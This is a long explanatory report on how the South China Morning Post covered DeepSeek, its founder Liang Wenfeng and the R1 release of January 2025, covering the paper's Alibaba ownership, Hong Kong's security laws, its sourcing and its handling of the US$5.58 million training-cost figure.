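# How the South China Morning Post covered DeepSeek and the R1 shock of January 2025

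## What was the R1 shock, and what kind of newspaper is the South China Morning Post?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time, and anyone could download it for free. A week later investors sold so many American technology shares that the little-known company made front pages around the world. The South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language daily in Hong Kong with reporters on the Chinese mainland, was well placed to cover the story. But its position was also awkward, because its owner, Alibaba, makes AI models that compete with DeepSeek's.

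### The events

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative investment fund, which trades using computer models rather than managers' judgement. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would research artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek that July to do this work, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

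The releases that led to the shock fell within a month. Liu and Qu (2025), in *The Sudden Rise of DeepSeek Shakes the Fundamental Logic of AI Investment*, a cover story for the Chinese business magazine Caixin Weekly, date the release of the V3 model to 26 December 2024, the public app to 15 January 2025 and R1 to 20 January. According to other accounts, the app was in Apple's US App Store from 10 January, so 15 January may be the date DeepSeek publicly announced it. The sell-off came on 27 January, when Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, lost about a sixth of its value in a day.

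Press accounts often conflate these releases. The low training cost that alarmed investors was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month before the market moved. R1 added the ability to work through hard problems at length. The free app made both models available to people who would never download a model themselves, and it rose to the top of the US App Store.

### What V3 and R1 are

V3 is a conventional LLM. In *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China’s narrative*, the SCMP's look back at the episode, Jiang, Cao and colleagues called it the "more traditional" of the two. Developers build such a model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each round, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. They then train the model further to answer questions.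 V3 starts answering as soon as it receives a question.

It was also cheap to run for its size, which Geopolitechs credited to two DeepSeek techniques. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the model's record of the text it has already processed. DeepSeekMoE (MoE stands for "mixture of experts") saves computation by splitting the network into many smaller parts and running only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them to produce each fragment of text.

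R1 is a reasoning model, an LLM trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek made it from the same base as V3, mainly by adding a stage of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks, and the training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In the app, a button switches between the two models. Given a tricky arithmetic puzzle, V3 replies straight away, while R1 first writes out a long stretch of working, often with false starts and checks. This takes more time and computing power, and it helps mostly on problems that have several steps.

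The American company OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1, the obvious model to compare with R1. According to Geopolitechs, R1 appeared four months after o1's preview version and one month after the full version. DeepSeek showed users R1's full reasoning, which OpenAI had kept hidden in o1.

DeepSeek also published the weights, or trained parameters, of both models, so that anyone with enough hardware could run or modify them. The press, including the SCMP, usually calls the models "open source", although DeepSeek did not release their training data. Other companies adopted the models within days. According to the digest that Caixin published with Liu and Qu's article, Microsoft added R1 to its model library on 29 January, Amazon's cloud service followed on 30 January, and Alibaba's cloud service offered both V3 and R1 by 3 February.

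R1's open weights also matter for judging the news coverage. Outsiders could test how good the model was without relying on DeepSeek or any newspaper. But readers needed reporters to find out who had built it, on which chips, with how much money and with what help from the Chinese state, because nobody could learn these things from the weights.

### The newspaper and its owner

Tse Tsan-tai, a writer and campaigner, and Alfred Cunningham, a British journalist, founded the SCMP in 1903. It has long been Hong Kong's English-language paper of record, and it markets itself abroad as a guide to China. South China Morning Post's *Corporate Overview* claims a global reach of 35 million and readers in 190 countries. Reach is a generous measure, far larger than a count of subscribers. The overview also lists more than 650 staff, most of them in Hong Kong, with teams in mainland China, Singapore and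 the US. Mainland censors block the paper's website, so its reporting on Chinese companies goes mainly to readers outside the mainland.

The technology desk has reporters in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong and follows DeepSeek closely. The paper's feed of articles filed under the founder's name, South China Morning Post's *Liang Wenfeng*, has at least a dozen entries for January 2026 alone. Some mention him only in passing, but others give details that few general newspapers would print, such as the contents of DeepSeek's technical papers or High-Flyer's investment return for 2025.

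Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, is the latest of the paper's wealthy owners. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation took the paper over in the 1980s, and the Malaysian tycoon Robert Kuok bought control in 1993. Alibaba announced its purchase on 11 December 2015 without naming a price (Alibaba, 2015). Three days later, the company disclosed in a stock-exchange filing that the price was HK$2.06 billion (US$266 million) in cash. *China's Alibaba pays $266M for influential HK newspaper* (Chan, 2015) reported the filing and noted fears of softer reporting under the new owner. The law firm Slaughter and May, which advised Alibaba, says the deal was completed on 5 April 2016.

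Alibaba was open about its aims in buying the South China Morning Post. Joseph Tsai, then its executive vice-chairman, said the company would use its digital skills to find the paper a worldwide readership, starting by removing the paywall, which came down in 2016 and returned in 2020. In an interview with the paper, he complained that Western news organisations cover China "through a very particular lens" and said the world needed more than one narrative. The same article gave a commercial reason: balanced reporting would help people abroad understand China and, through that, Alibaba's business. Alibaba therefore bought the paper partly in the hope of changing how foreigners see China. That motive is compatible with honest journalism, but readers of the paper's stories about Chinese technological success should know about it.

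Alibaba still owns the South China Morning Post, whose corporate website described Alibaba Group as "the owner of SCMP" in July 2026. After reports in 2021 that Beijing was pressing Alibaba to sell the paper, Gary Liu, then the SCMP's chief executive, told staff that no sale was under way.

### Alibaba's stake in the story

Alibaba develops Qwen, a family of LLMs that competes directly with DeepSeek's. On 28 January 2025, the day after the sell-off, Alibaba's cloud division upgraded its flagship model, Qwen2.5-Max, as a rival to DeepSeek's V3, according to the digest of Liu and Qu's article. Alibaba aims to reach US$100 billion in AI revenue within five years, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba to sell gaming arm for US$1.5 billion in boost to* (2026).

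It is less clear which way this interest would push the coverage. Alibaba competes with DeepSeek, so its newspaper might play DeepSeek down. But Alibaba also earns money by hosting DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek built several of the small versions of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen models by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Both companies look good in a story about Chinese AI as a whole catching up with America. Any bias is therefore at least as likely to appear as undue enthusiasm for the whole Chinese industry, or a habit of working Qwen into stories about DeepSeek, as it is to appear as coldness towards DeepSeek.

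The paper's side has answered the general worry several times. Tsai promised in the 2015 interview with the paper that "we will let the editors decide the editorial policy". The Star's *Alibaba's Jack Ma pledges not to interfere in SCMP editorial independence* (2016) reports a similar pledge by Alibaba's founder in April 2016. Liu later said in a podcast interview that Alibaba had never meddled in the journalism. These assurances come from interested parties, and outsiders have little means of testing them. It is easier to check whether the paper discloses its ownership. A March 2026 opinion piece in the South China Morning Post that discussed Qwen included a note in brackets that Alibaba owns the paper.

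One clash between Alibaba and the SCMP is on record, from before Alibaba bought the paper. Alibaba complained that an SCMP interview had misquoted Ma on the 1989 crackdown in Beijing and demanded a correction, which the editor-in-chief refused. It is unclear whether an editor could refuse as easily under Alibaba's ownership. That ownership creates a conflict of interest, but the idea that it has altered an article about DeepSeek is a suspicion.

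### The security laws

In June 2020, after a year of mass protests, Beijing imposed a National Security Law on Hong Kong that punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Hong Kong's legislature added a security ordinance in March 2024, so both laws were in force when R1 came out. State Media Monitor's *Hong Kong*, a survey of government control over the media, records that the news outlets Apple Daily, Stand News and Citizen News closed between 2021 and 2022. Jimmy Lai, the founder of Apple Daily, received a 20-year prison sentence in February 2026.

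Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation based in Paris, ranked Hong Kong 140th in its 2025 index. The city fell five places and entered the lowest category, "very serious", for the first time, according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong falls to 140th in global press freedom index* (2025). Its rank stayed the same in 2026, while its score fell slightly. Hong Kong's government rejects the index and calls RSF a tool of anti-China forces, but the closures and prison terms are facts regardless of the ranking. In a safety guide for journalists, RSF (2025) counted 11 journalists and press-freedom defenders in detention in Hong Kong and 114 in mainland China. The mainland figure is relevant to the SCMP because part of its technology desk works there.

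Such laws usually make journalists cautious, which is hard to observe from outside. *Hong Kong*, a 2026 Reuters Institute country profile by Hong Kong scholars, finds that journalists censor themselves more because the legal limits are vague. The South China Morning Post has also covered the problem, quoting scholars who feared that self-censorship would become the "new normal" after another outlet deleted thousands of commentaries. But conditions in the city do not determine how any one newsroom behaves.

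The fullest inside account of the SCMP under the security law is an essay by Peter Langan, a former senior editor, for the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, FCCJ (2026). After the police raid on Apple Daily in June 2021, he writes, colleagues began to second-guess their story ideas. He asked the editor-in-chief, Tammy Tam, whether Beijing had contacted the paper's news leadership or given it guidance on coverage, and she said no. Chow Chung-yan, then executive editor and now editor-in-chief, told staff not to worry, because the paper's reporters already worked on the mainland and were used to the rules there. His reassurance can also be read as an admission that mainland rules already shaped part of the paper's work.

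Langan resigned because the SCMP would not publish his three-month investigation into human rights abuses in Xinjiang, in western China, and his account needs to be read with that grievance in mind. The paper said the work had failed its verification process and publishing standards. Langan does, however, praise the SCMP's reporting on the 2019 protests and on the first weeks of Covid-19 in Wuhan.

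In other disputes, too, there is a record of what the paper did but not of why. In 2017 the SCMP withdrew a column about business links to the family of a senior Communist Party figure, citing "multiple unverifiable insinuations", and the columnist resigned. In 2018 it interviewed Gui Minhai, a Hong Kong bookseller with Swedish citizenship, in a Chinese detention facility. The government had arranged the meeting, and guards were present. Gui's daughter called the paper complicit in his humiliation. Liu replied that the interview had come without conditions and that the article had mentioned the guards. This case offers the firmest evidence of the group because the paper itself acknowledged the circumstances of the interview.

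The case of Minnie Chan, the SCMP's defence reporter, rests on much less evidence. She travelled to Beijing for a conference in October 2023 and has not come back. The paper has said she is dealing with a private matter. Friends suspect she was arrested, though Langan, her former colleague, himself calls this speculation.

None of these disputes involved the technology desk, and a report on R1's test scores carries little obvious legal risk. Other parts of the DeepSeek story carry more, because Hong Kong's 2024 ordinance includes secrets about technological development in its definition of state secrets. A reporter who asks how a Chinese laboratory obtained restricted American chips, or what it does for the armed forces, could be seeking information that the definition covers.

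## What did the paper find out about DeepSeek and its founder, and from whom?

DeepSeek told reporters almost nothing in January 2025 and left requests for comment unanswered, so journalists relied mostly on information that was already public. The SCMP drew mainly on two interviews that Liang had given to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024. It also used company records, the author lists of technical papers and the memories of a former employee. By mid-2026, when DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors, SCMP reporters also had sources who knew what Liang was telling those investors.

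### Who wrote about DeepSeek first

High-Flyer made its AI plans public on 14 April 2023, in a post on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Within three days its managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, denied rumours that the fund would use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to trade shares, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*, an English-language report with a source inside the fund. In May, 36Kr's sister title Waves published the first interview with Liang. Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) also repeated another Chinese outlet's count that at most five companies in China, including High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI.

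DeepSeek became better known a year later by starting a price war. On 6 May 2024 it released V2, the predecessor of V3, and charged about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, cut its price to 0.8 yuan on 15 May. Alibaba's cloud division then charged even less, and four hours later Baidu made two of its models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. The Financial Times had published an article on the "quant fund-turned-AI pioneer" by July 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk ran a profile of DeepSeek that December. The online encyclopedia entry *High Flyer* cites both.

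*Meet DeepSeek* (Jiang and Perez, 2025) began the SCMP's run of profiles in the first days of 2025. It is unclear whether the paper had written about the company before. The price war, which drew in the SCMP's owner, Alibaba, would have been an obvious occasion. Either way, the Chinese business press had described High-Flyer's AI ambitions some 20 months before R1 made them world news.

### What Liang told 36Kr

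Almost every later profile of Liang draws on the two Waves interviews. The second, from July 2024, is richer. In it, Liang told the interviewer, Yu, that the price war had surprised him. He said DeepSeek had set its price by adding a small margin to its costs, and he had not expected anyone to follow by selling at a loss.

He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. DeepSeek worked on new model designs to close this gap, while most Chinese companies copied the design of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta.

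Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he told Yu; the problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He also gave practical reasons for publishing openly. Rivals would catch up with a closed model anyway, he argued, so DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, and talented engineers like to see others build on their work. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from a job or degree abroad. Most were new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, or people a few years out of university.

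These are a founder's statements about his own company, and the interview is admiring. Yu introduces Liang as a "technological idealist" who puts right and wrong before profit and loss. But Yu also talked to DeepSeek researchers and others in the industry, which few later writers managed to do.

### The profiles of January 2025

Jiang and Perez built *Meet DeepSeek* around a New Year's Day post on X by Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at Nvidia, who praised DeepSeek as "the biggest dark horse" among developers of open models. They added V3's size and reported training cost. Fan was well qualified to judge an AI model, but he was commenting on published work, as any expert abroad could.

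The paper did more research for its next profile, *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, published before R1's release. Jiang went through the names on V3's technical report, looked them up on career websites and interviewed former employees. The technical report credits 150 researchers and engineers, and 31 others who worked on data. DeepSeek had singled out two of them for key work on multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving technique in its models. Gao Huazuo had graduated in physics from Peking University in 2017, and Zeng Wangding had started a master's degree only in 2021. Jiang noted that most Chinese AI start-ups preferred experienced researchers or people with foreign doctorates. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the paper's request for comment.

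One former employee, who spoke anonymously because he had no permission to talk, described how Liang worked. According to the fuller copy of the article in The Korea Times, Liang would make suggestions in group discussions and let his young colleagues decide whether to follow them, and the suggestions often worked. The employee thought him more of a mentor than a boss. This is one person's admiring impression, but it fits what Yu's contacts had said six months earlier, when they called Liang more of a geek than a boss. The paper got this account itself, before the sell-off sent other news organisations looking for the same people.

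The third profile was an explainer for readers who had just heard of DeepSeek. It survives in syndication as The Korea Times' *How tech start-up DeepSeek emerged as unlikely game changer* (2025), dated 30 January. Liang's views on innovation, hiring and chips come from the 36Kr interviews, which the explainer credits. The company's registered capital of 10 million yuan comes from Tianyancha, a service that compiles Chinese company records, and High-Flyer's statement of purpose comes from its WeChat post. The size of the R1 team, about 200 authors with 18 core contributors, comes from the technical paper. A reader with good Chinese could have assembled nearly all of this from published sources. The explainer was still useful because few of the paper's readers could have done so in the last week of January, and they could see where each piece of information came from.

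The South China Morning Post dates DeepSeek's launch to May 2023, as Reuters did, rather than July. Liang was already describing the project in his first Waves interview that May, so the two dates may refer to the project's announcement and the company's formal founding.

### Liang and High-Flyer

The explainer gives the paper's fullest account of Liang's life. He was born in 1985 in Zhanjiang, in the southern province of Guangdong, the son of a primary-school teacher. He entered Zhejiang University in Hangzhou in 2002 and left with a master's degree in 2010. As a student he became interested in trading with machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data. He founded High-Flyer in 2015, and by the end of 2017 AI models ran nearly all of its operations. The fund's assets passed 10 billion yuan by 2019 and briefly exceeded 100 billion yuan (about US$14 billion) in 2021.

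Other accounts differ in the details. Bloomberg reported, in a profile that TechCentral republished on 28 January 2025, that High-Flyer brought machine learning into its products in 2018 and had more than 90 billion yuan in assets in 2021. Lu, in a 2020 interview translated in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, claimed that the strategy had centred on AI from the start, which was also good marketing. The differences over Liang's degree matter slightly more. Jiang, like Yu, wrote that he "studied AI", which makes his path to DeepSeek look more direct than it was. The explainer gives his subject as information engineering. A classmate's recollections, translated as *What kind of person is DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng*, describe a gifted builder of electronic systems who won a national design contest in his final undergraduate year and spent a year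 on sensor systems before his master's.

Ngo (2025) reports in *From gifted student to billionaire CEO*, an article for the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress, that a High-Flyer recruitment post described a "Mr. L" who started with 80,000 yuan in 2008, earned over 100 per cent a year for seven years and eventually became a billionaire. This account of the founder's early trading deserves caution, because doubling 80,000 yuan seven times gives only about 10 million. Either the returns were far above 100 per cent or most of the fortune came later, from the fund.

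The SCMP's long article on how DeepSeek "changed China's narrative" covered the fund's bad year. Jiang and colleagues wrote that High-Flyer issued a public statement on 28 January 2022 denying that it and similar funds had caused a plunge in Chinese shares. High-Flyer said managers of other large funds had told it the same, and asked people not to believe the gossip. The article also said Liang was reportedly the donor who gave 138 million yuan (US$19 million) to Chinese charities in 2022 under the pseudonym "an ordinary little pig", a nod to a story by the satirist Wang Xiaobo.

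The same passage twice calls High-Flyer's business "quantum trading" instead of "quantitative trading". The slip is easy to make because traders shorten "quantitative" to "quant", and the Spanish translation of a Financial Times profile contains the same error. It is still an odd mistake for a technology desk to make in an article with four bylines.

Bloomberg reported more of what had gone wrong. In December 2021, a month before the denial, High-Flyer had apologised to investors for record losses at some of its funds. It blamed mistimed trades by its AI and said "we feel deeply guilty". Three months later its head of marketing advised some clients to take their money out, and by early 2025 its assets had fallen to around 60 billion yuan. This history makes the denial seem less confident, because High-Flyer was losing money while small investors blamed funds like it for their own losses.

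High-Flyer's stock of chips is the part of its history that matters most for DeepSeek. According to the explainer, Liang said in May 2023, without elaborating, that the company had more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. Ma (2025) writes in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, a Fortune article from the day of the sell-off, that the buying began in 2021, before the American restrictions. The GPU figure ultimately comes from the company. Bloomberg reported it alongside an outside analyst's guess that DeepSeek needed at least 50,000 chips of a more powerful type.

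### The village

Liang went home to Mililing, a village near Zhanjiang, for the Lunar New Year at the end of January 2025. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng gets hero's welcome*, the paper's first coverage of the visit, relies on social media and on the Yangcheng Evening News, a state-backed newspaper in Guangzhou. Its account of Liang teaching himself senior high-school mathematics early comes from a villager who spoke to that newspaper. The SCMP article also cites The Wall Street Journal's finding that Liang wrote the preface to the Chinese edition of a book about Jim Simons, the American mathematician who made a fortune in quantitative trading.

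A later article by Yan, *Hometown of DeepSeek founder becomes tourist hotspot, renovations paid by government*, was similarly sourced. Yan wrote from Shanghai and took the news of tree planting, road widening and demolitions from a Chinese newspaper.

The paper published its own report from the village, *From Gifted Student to AI Hero* (Feng, 2025), on 19 April 2025 under a Mililing dateline. Four days later, Ngo quoted a resident who had told the SCMP that some visitors took soil, stones and pieces of leaves as souvenirs.

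The Financial Times had quoted Mililing villagers earlier, in a profile from the holiday that is available in Spanish as El Cronista's *Quién es Liang Wenfeng, el fundador de DeepSeek*. One of the villagers used to play football with Liang. The profile also quotes one of his secondary-school teachers, who remembered a well-mannered boy who was good at mathematics and liked comics. None of the neighbours could say much about his present life.

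### How other newsrooms compare

The Financial Times also talked to people who knew Liang as an adult. A rival fund manager said that Liang still wrote code every day while the others managed people and money. Another warned that when Liang suddenly went silent, he was thinking, not being rude. A third trader hoped that DeepSeek's success would make Beijing kinder to quantitative funds. DeepSeek and Liang did not reply to the newspaper.

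Bloomberg had a named source, Zihan Wang, a doctoral student at Northwestern University in the US who had spent six months at DeepSeek as an intern in 2024. He said the company was run much like a research laboratory and that Liang did many experiments himself. Wang's account is easier to assess than the one the SCMP got from an anonymous employee, because readers know who he is and when he was there.

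Reuters had the least access of the three. In its profile, carried by Business Recorder, it reported that DeepSeek did not respond to an interview request, and it took Liang's views from the two Waves interviews. For a separate Reuters article on High-Flyer's change of course, Baptista used the same WeChat post as the SCMP.

The SCMP was ahead of Bloomberg in finding an insider but behind the Financial Times in reporting from the village. All three relied on 36Kr for Liang's own words. The SCMP's advantage was smaller than one might expect of a newspaper with technology reporters in Beijing and Shanghai.

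Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 that foreign outlets struggle to get journalists' visas and that China does not usually let its own citizens work as correspondents for them. As a result, she said, most reporters cover Chinese companies by telephone and online. China regulates reporters from Hong Kong separately from foreign correspondents, so these restrictions may not affect the SCMP in the same way.

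She also said that Chinese entrepreneurs prefer to keep quiet, and that English-language media make them especially nervous because anything they say can become part of a story about China against America. With a domestic outlet, they can at least be sure that their words won't sound critical of the authorities. That helps explain why Liang spoke to 36Kr. But an engineer in Hangzhou has much the same reason to avoid the SCMP as to avoid Reuters. Such a person would fear a headline like the "young geniuses" one, about a team out "to beat US giants".

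Zhou also managed to report on DeepSeek from a distance. After R1 came out, she followed the company's researchers on X, where they were proudly discussing technical problems with American colleagues, and she found sources for an article on how DeepSeek keeps its talent in China.

### Access after the shock

DeepSeek said little in public during 2025. It announced its August update to V3 in a brief message to one of its WeChat user groups, and the SCMP based its report on that message. DeepSeek's first notable public comment in months came on 7 November, when Chen Deli, a senior researcher, joined a panel at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen. Chen said that AI would help people in the short term but could threaten jobs within five to ten years, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. He wanted AI companies to tell the public which professions were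 likely to disappear.

DeepSeek's representative spoke at a public event, so the SCMP had no exclusive. Hong Kong's public broadcaster covered the speech the same evening in RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), two days before the SCMP's article. *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*, published by DIGITIMES in Taipei, cites the SCMP's article as a source. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column, *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (2025), treated the remarks as worth attention partly because the company had skipped nearly every major technology conference since February.

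The SCMP continued to learn a good deal from documents. When DeepSeek updated the R1 paper in January 2026, the SCMP concluded from it that all 18 core contributors were still with the company, despite fierce competition for staff. This was a real finding, though it relied on DeepSeek's own account of its team. The newspaper had also followed up on Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher whom the phone maker Xiaomi had reportedly offered 10 million yuan a year. In November 2025 it reported, citing her own WeChat post, that she had joined Xiaomi.

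In April 2026 the SCMP reported on Liang's long absence from public view and his growing hold on the company. Digital Today's summary of that report cites company records in which his stake rose from 1 to 34 per cent. Bloomberg had put his stake at 84 per cent a year earlier, so the registered figure probably covers only what he held in his own name. For the pricing of the V4 model, released that spring, the paper used an outside benchmark firm. South China Morning Post's *China's DeepSeek prices new V4 AI model at 97% below OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the cost of running the benchmark firm's tests as about US$113 for the smaller V4 Flash and US$4,811 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

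The clearest sign of better access came in June 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported from one source that DeepSeek had raised around 50 billion yuan at a value of about 400 billion yuan (US$59.2 billion), including some 20 billion yuan of Liang's own money. Jiang calls Liang's share "nearly half", but by these figures it is 40 per cent. A month later, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world's richest creator of AI models* (2026) put Liang's fortune at US$36 billion.

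According to another of Jiang's sources, Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted only to do whatever made its models more intelligent. The paper reported this private conversation within weeks, whereas in January 2025 it had been quoting a six-month-old interview. The funding round may explain much of the change, since a company that had relied on its founder's fund for money suddenly had to talk to outsiders, who in turn talk to reporters.

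In July a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting with potential investors, also held in May, spread on Chinese social media. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported its main theme as "restraint": low prices, open models and no rush for profit. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was genuine, but a month before the leak Jiang's source had described Liang's single-minded pursuit of AGI in much the same terms. If the source was describing the same meeting, the SCMP had independent grounds for taking the transcript seriously.

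## How did it report the training-cost claims, and did they hold up?

DeepSeek's figure of US$5.58 million was a credible estimate of the cost of renting the chips for V3's final training run. It did not cover the rest of V3's development or R1's extra training. In January 2025 the SCMP repeatedly printed the low cost as fact. By the first week of February it was attributing the figure to DeepSeek and mentioning doubts.

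### Where the figure comes from

Jiang and Perez wrote at the start of January that V3 was "trained in around two months at a cost of US$5.58 million". They named no source in that sentence, but the figure matches the one in DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated it by counting GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) and multiplying them by an assumed rent of US$2 each. The processors were H800s, chips with reduced capability that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls.

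| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at US$2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | US$5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | US$0.238 million |
| Post-training (learning to answer well) | 5,000 | US$0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | US$5.576 million |

DeepSeek ran 2,048 of these chips at once. Dividing the total by 2,048 gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days, so "around two months" was right too.

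The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. The total is therefore the approximate market value of the chip time, which DeepSeek may never have paid. It rises or falls in proportion to the assumed rent, so at US$4 an hour the same run would cost about US$11 million.

In the sentence after the total, DeepSeek warned that it had left out earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, developers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The total also excludes salaries and data collection. During post-training, V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model. Even so, DeepSeek called the sum "our total training costs", which made it easy to misread.

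### How the newspapers worded it

Jiang and Perez also wrote that DeepSeek had developed V3 at a fraction of the "capital outlay" of other technology companies. This was a bigger mistake than the missing attribution, because capital outlay includes buying the chips and building the data centres, whereas DeepSeek had calculated only the cost of renting chips for two months.

Later in January, Jiang wrote in the "young geniuses" profile that DeepSeek had trained V3 "for only $6 million", again stating the figure as fact. He added that Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, had called this a "joke of a budget". The quotation makes the figure sound confirmed by an expert, but Karpathy was presumably reacting to the same technical report as everyone else.

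After the sell-off, the summary under the headline of Zhuang and Zhang's *What does rise of AI firm DeepSeek mean for US-China tech war* described a "powerful, low-cost AI model". The paper's explainer of 30 January, in the copy carried by The Korea Times, said both models "were built at a fraction of the cost" of their rivals, although DeepSeek had not yet published any cost for R1.

China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, had been more guarded a month earlier. In *China's new AI model claims to beat competitors*, Cheng (2024) wrote that the company "claimed it only spent $5.5 million". The verb isn't strong evidence of scepticism, since Cheng also used it for the test results, but it made clear that the figure came from the company.

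Reuters came closest to describing the figure correctly. Its explainer, which Interaksyon carried as *What is DeepSeek and why is it disrupting the AI sector* (2025), reported that DeepSeek had written in a paper that training V3 took "less than $6 million worth of computing power". That gives the source, the right model and what the sum covers. Another Reuters story, which DealStreetAsia carried as *China's DeepSeek sows doubts on Big Tech's billion-dollar AI spending* (2025), was less precise, describing the same sum as the claimed cost "to build an AI model".

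Fortune gave much more space to doubts but attached the cost to the wrong model. On the day of the sell-off, McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, wrote that DeepSeek "says it made its new R1 model in two months for under $6 million". DeepSeek's figure was for V3, the model that the SCMP's unattributed sentence had been about.

### The doubts, and when the SCMP reported them

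McKenna's sceptics made different objections. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the American company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, more powerful Nvidia chips that the export controls kept from China. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on X. Asia Times later pointed out that Wang offered no evidence. Even if DeepSeek owned those chips, they would affect the cost of V3 only if DeepSeek had secretly used them to train it.

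Gavin Baker, an investor at the Boston hedge fund Atreides Management, had a better argument, because anyone could check it. He quoted DeepSeek's own list of what its cost figure excluded, and concluded that a laboratory could do a US$6 million training run only after spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on research, though he gave no source for that amount. He also accepted that R1 was far cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1, and thought this mattered more than the training figure.

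The SCMP was reporting such doubts by the first week of February, about a week after Fortune. In *World's top AI brains debate if DeepSeek's model is a game changer*, Feng attributed the cost figure to the company ("DeepSeek said") and opened by warning against exaggerating its success. The doubts about cost begin in the sixteenth paragraph of The Korea Times' copy of the article (2025), with one sentence mentioning "plenty of doubts about the true cost and training methodology". Zheng Xiaoqing, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, then points out that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

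This account was brief but accurate, and Zheng's objection was the important one. It was hardly new, though, because the exclusions had been public since December, in the same technical report whose author list Jiang had searched for his profile. Zheng's remarks on the effect on chip sales came from an interview with another newspaper, the National Business Daily.

### Was the figure plausible?

The research organisation Epoch AI tested DeepSeek's figure by estimating how much computation the training required. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To complete them in 55 days, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800 chips would have needed to run at only about 23 per cent of their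 maximum speed.

That is an unimpressive rate, so Epoch AI thought the cost was, if anything, high for such a model. It attributed the low efficiency to V3's design, which places the network's "experts" on different chips that lose time sending data to one another. Epoch AI also responded to people who thought V3 was too good for its budget. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much computation and performed worse, but it lacked several of DeepSeek's improvements.

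The calculation shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but it is not an audit, because the figure for the amount of training data comes from DeepSeek itself. Anyone can check the model's size from the files DeepSeek published.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reached very different numbers because it estimated the cost of hardware used for more than training. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They put the servers at about US$1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at US$944 million. They wrote that High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

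If they are right, the V3 run used about 4 per cent of the chips for two months, and both sums could be correct. Patel and colleagues compared the US$6 million headline figure to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They wrote that multi-head latent attention alone had taken a team several months to develop.

The firm's own figures also need care, because they are what an outsider believes about a secretive company. Of the 50,000 Hoppers, it counted about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, not the 50,000 H100s that Wang had claimed. The rest were apparently H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time, and DeepSeek had ordered some of these but not yet received them.

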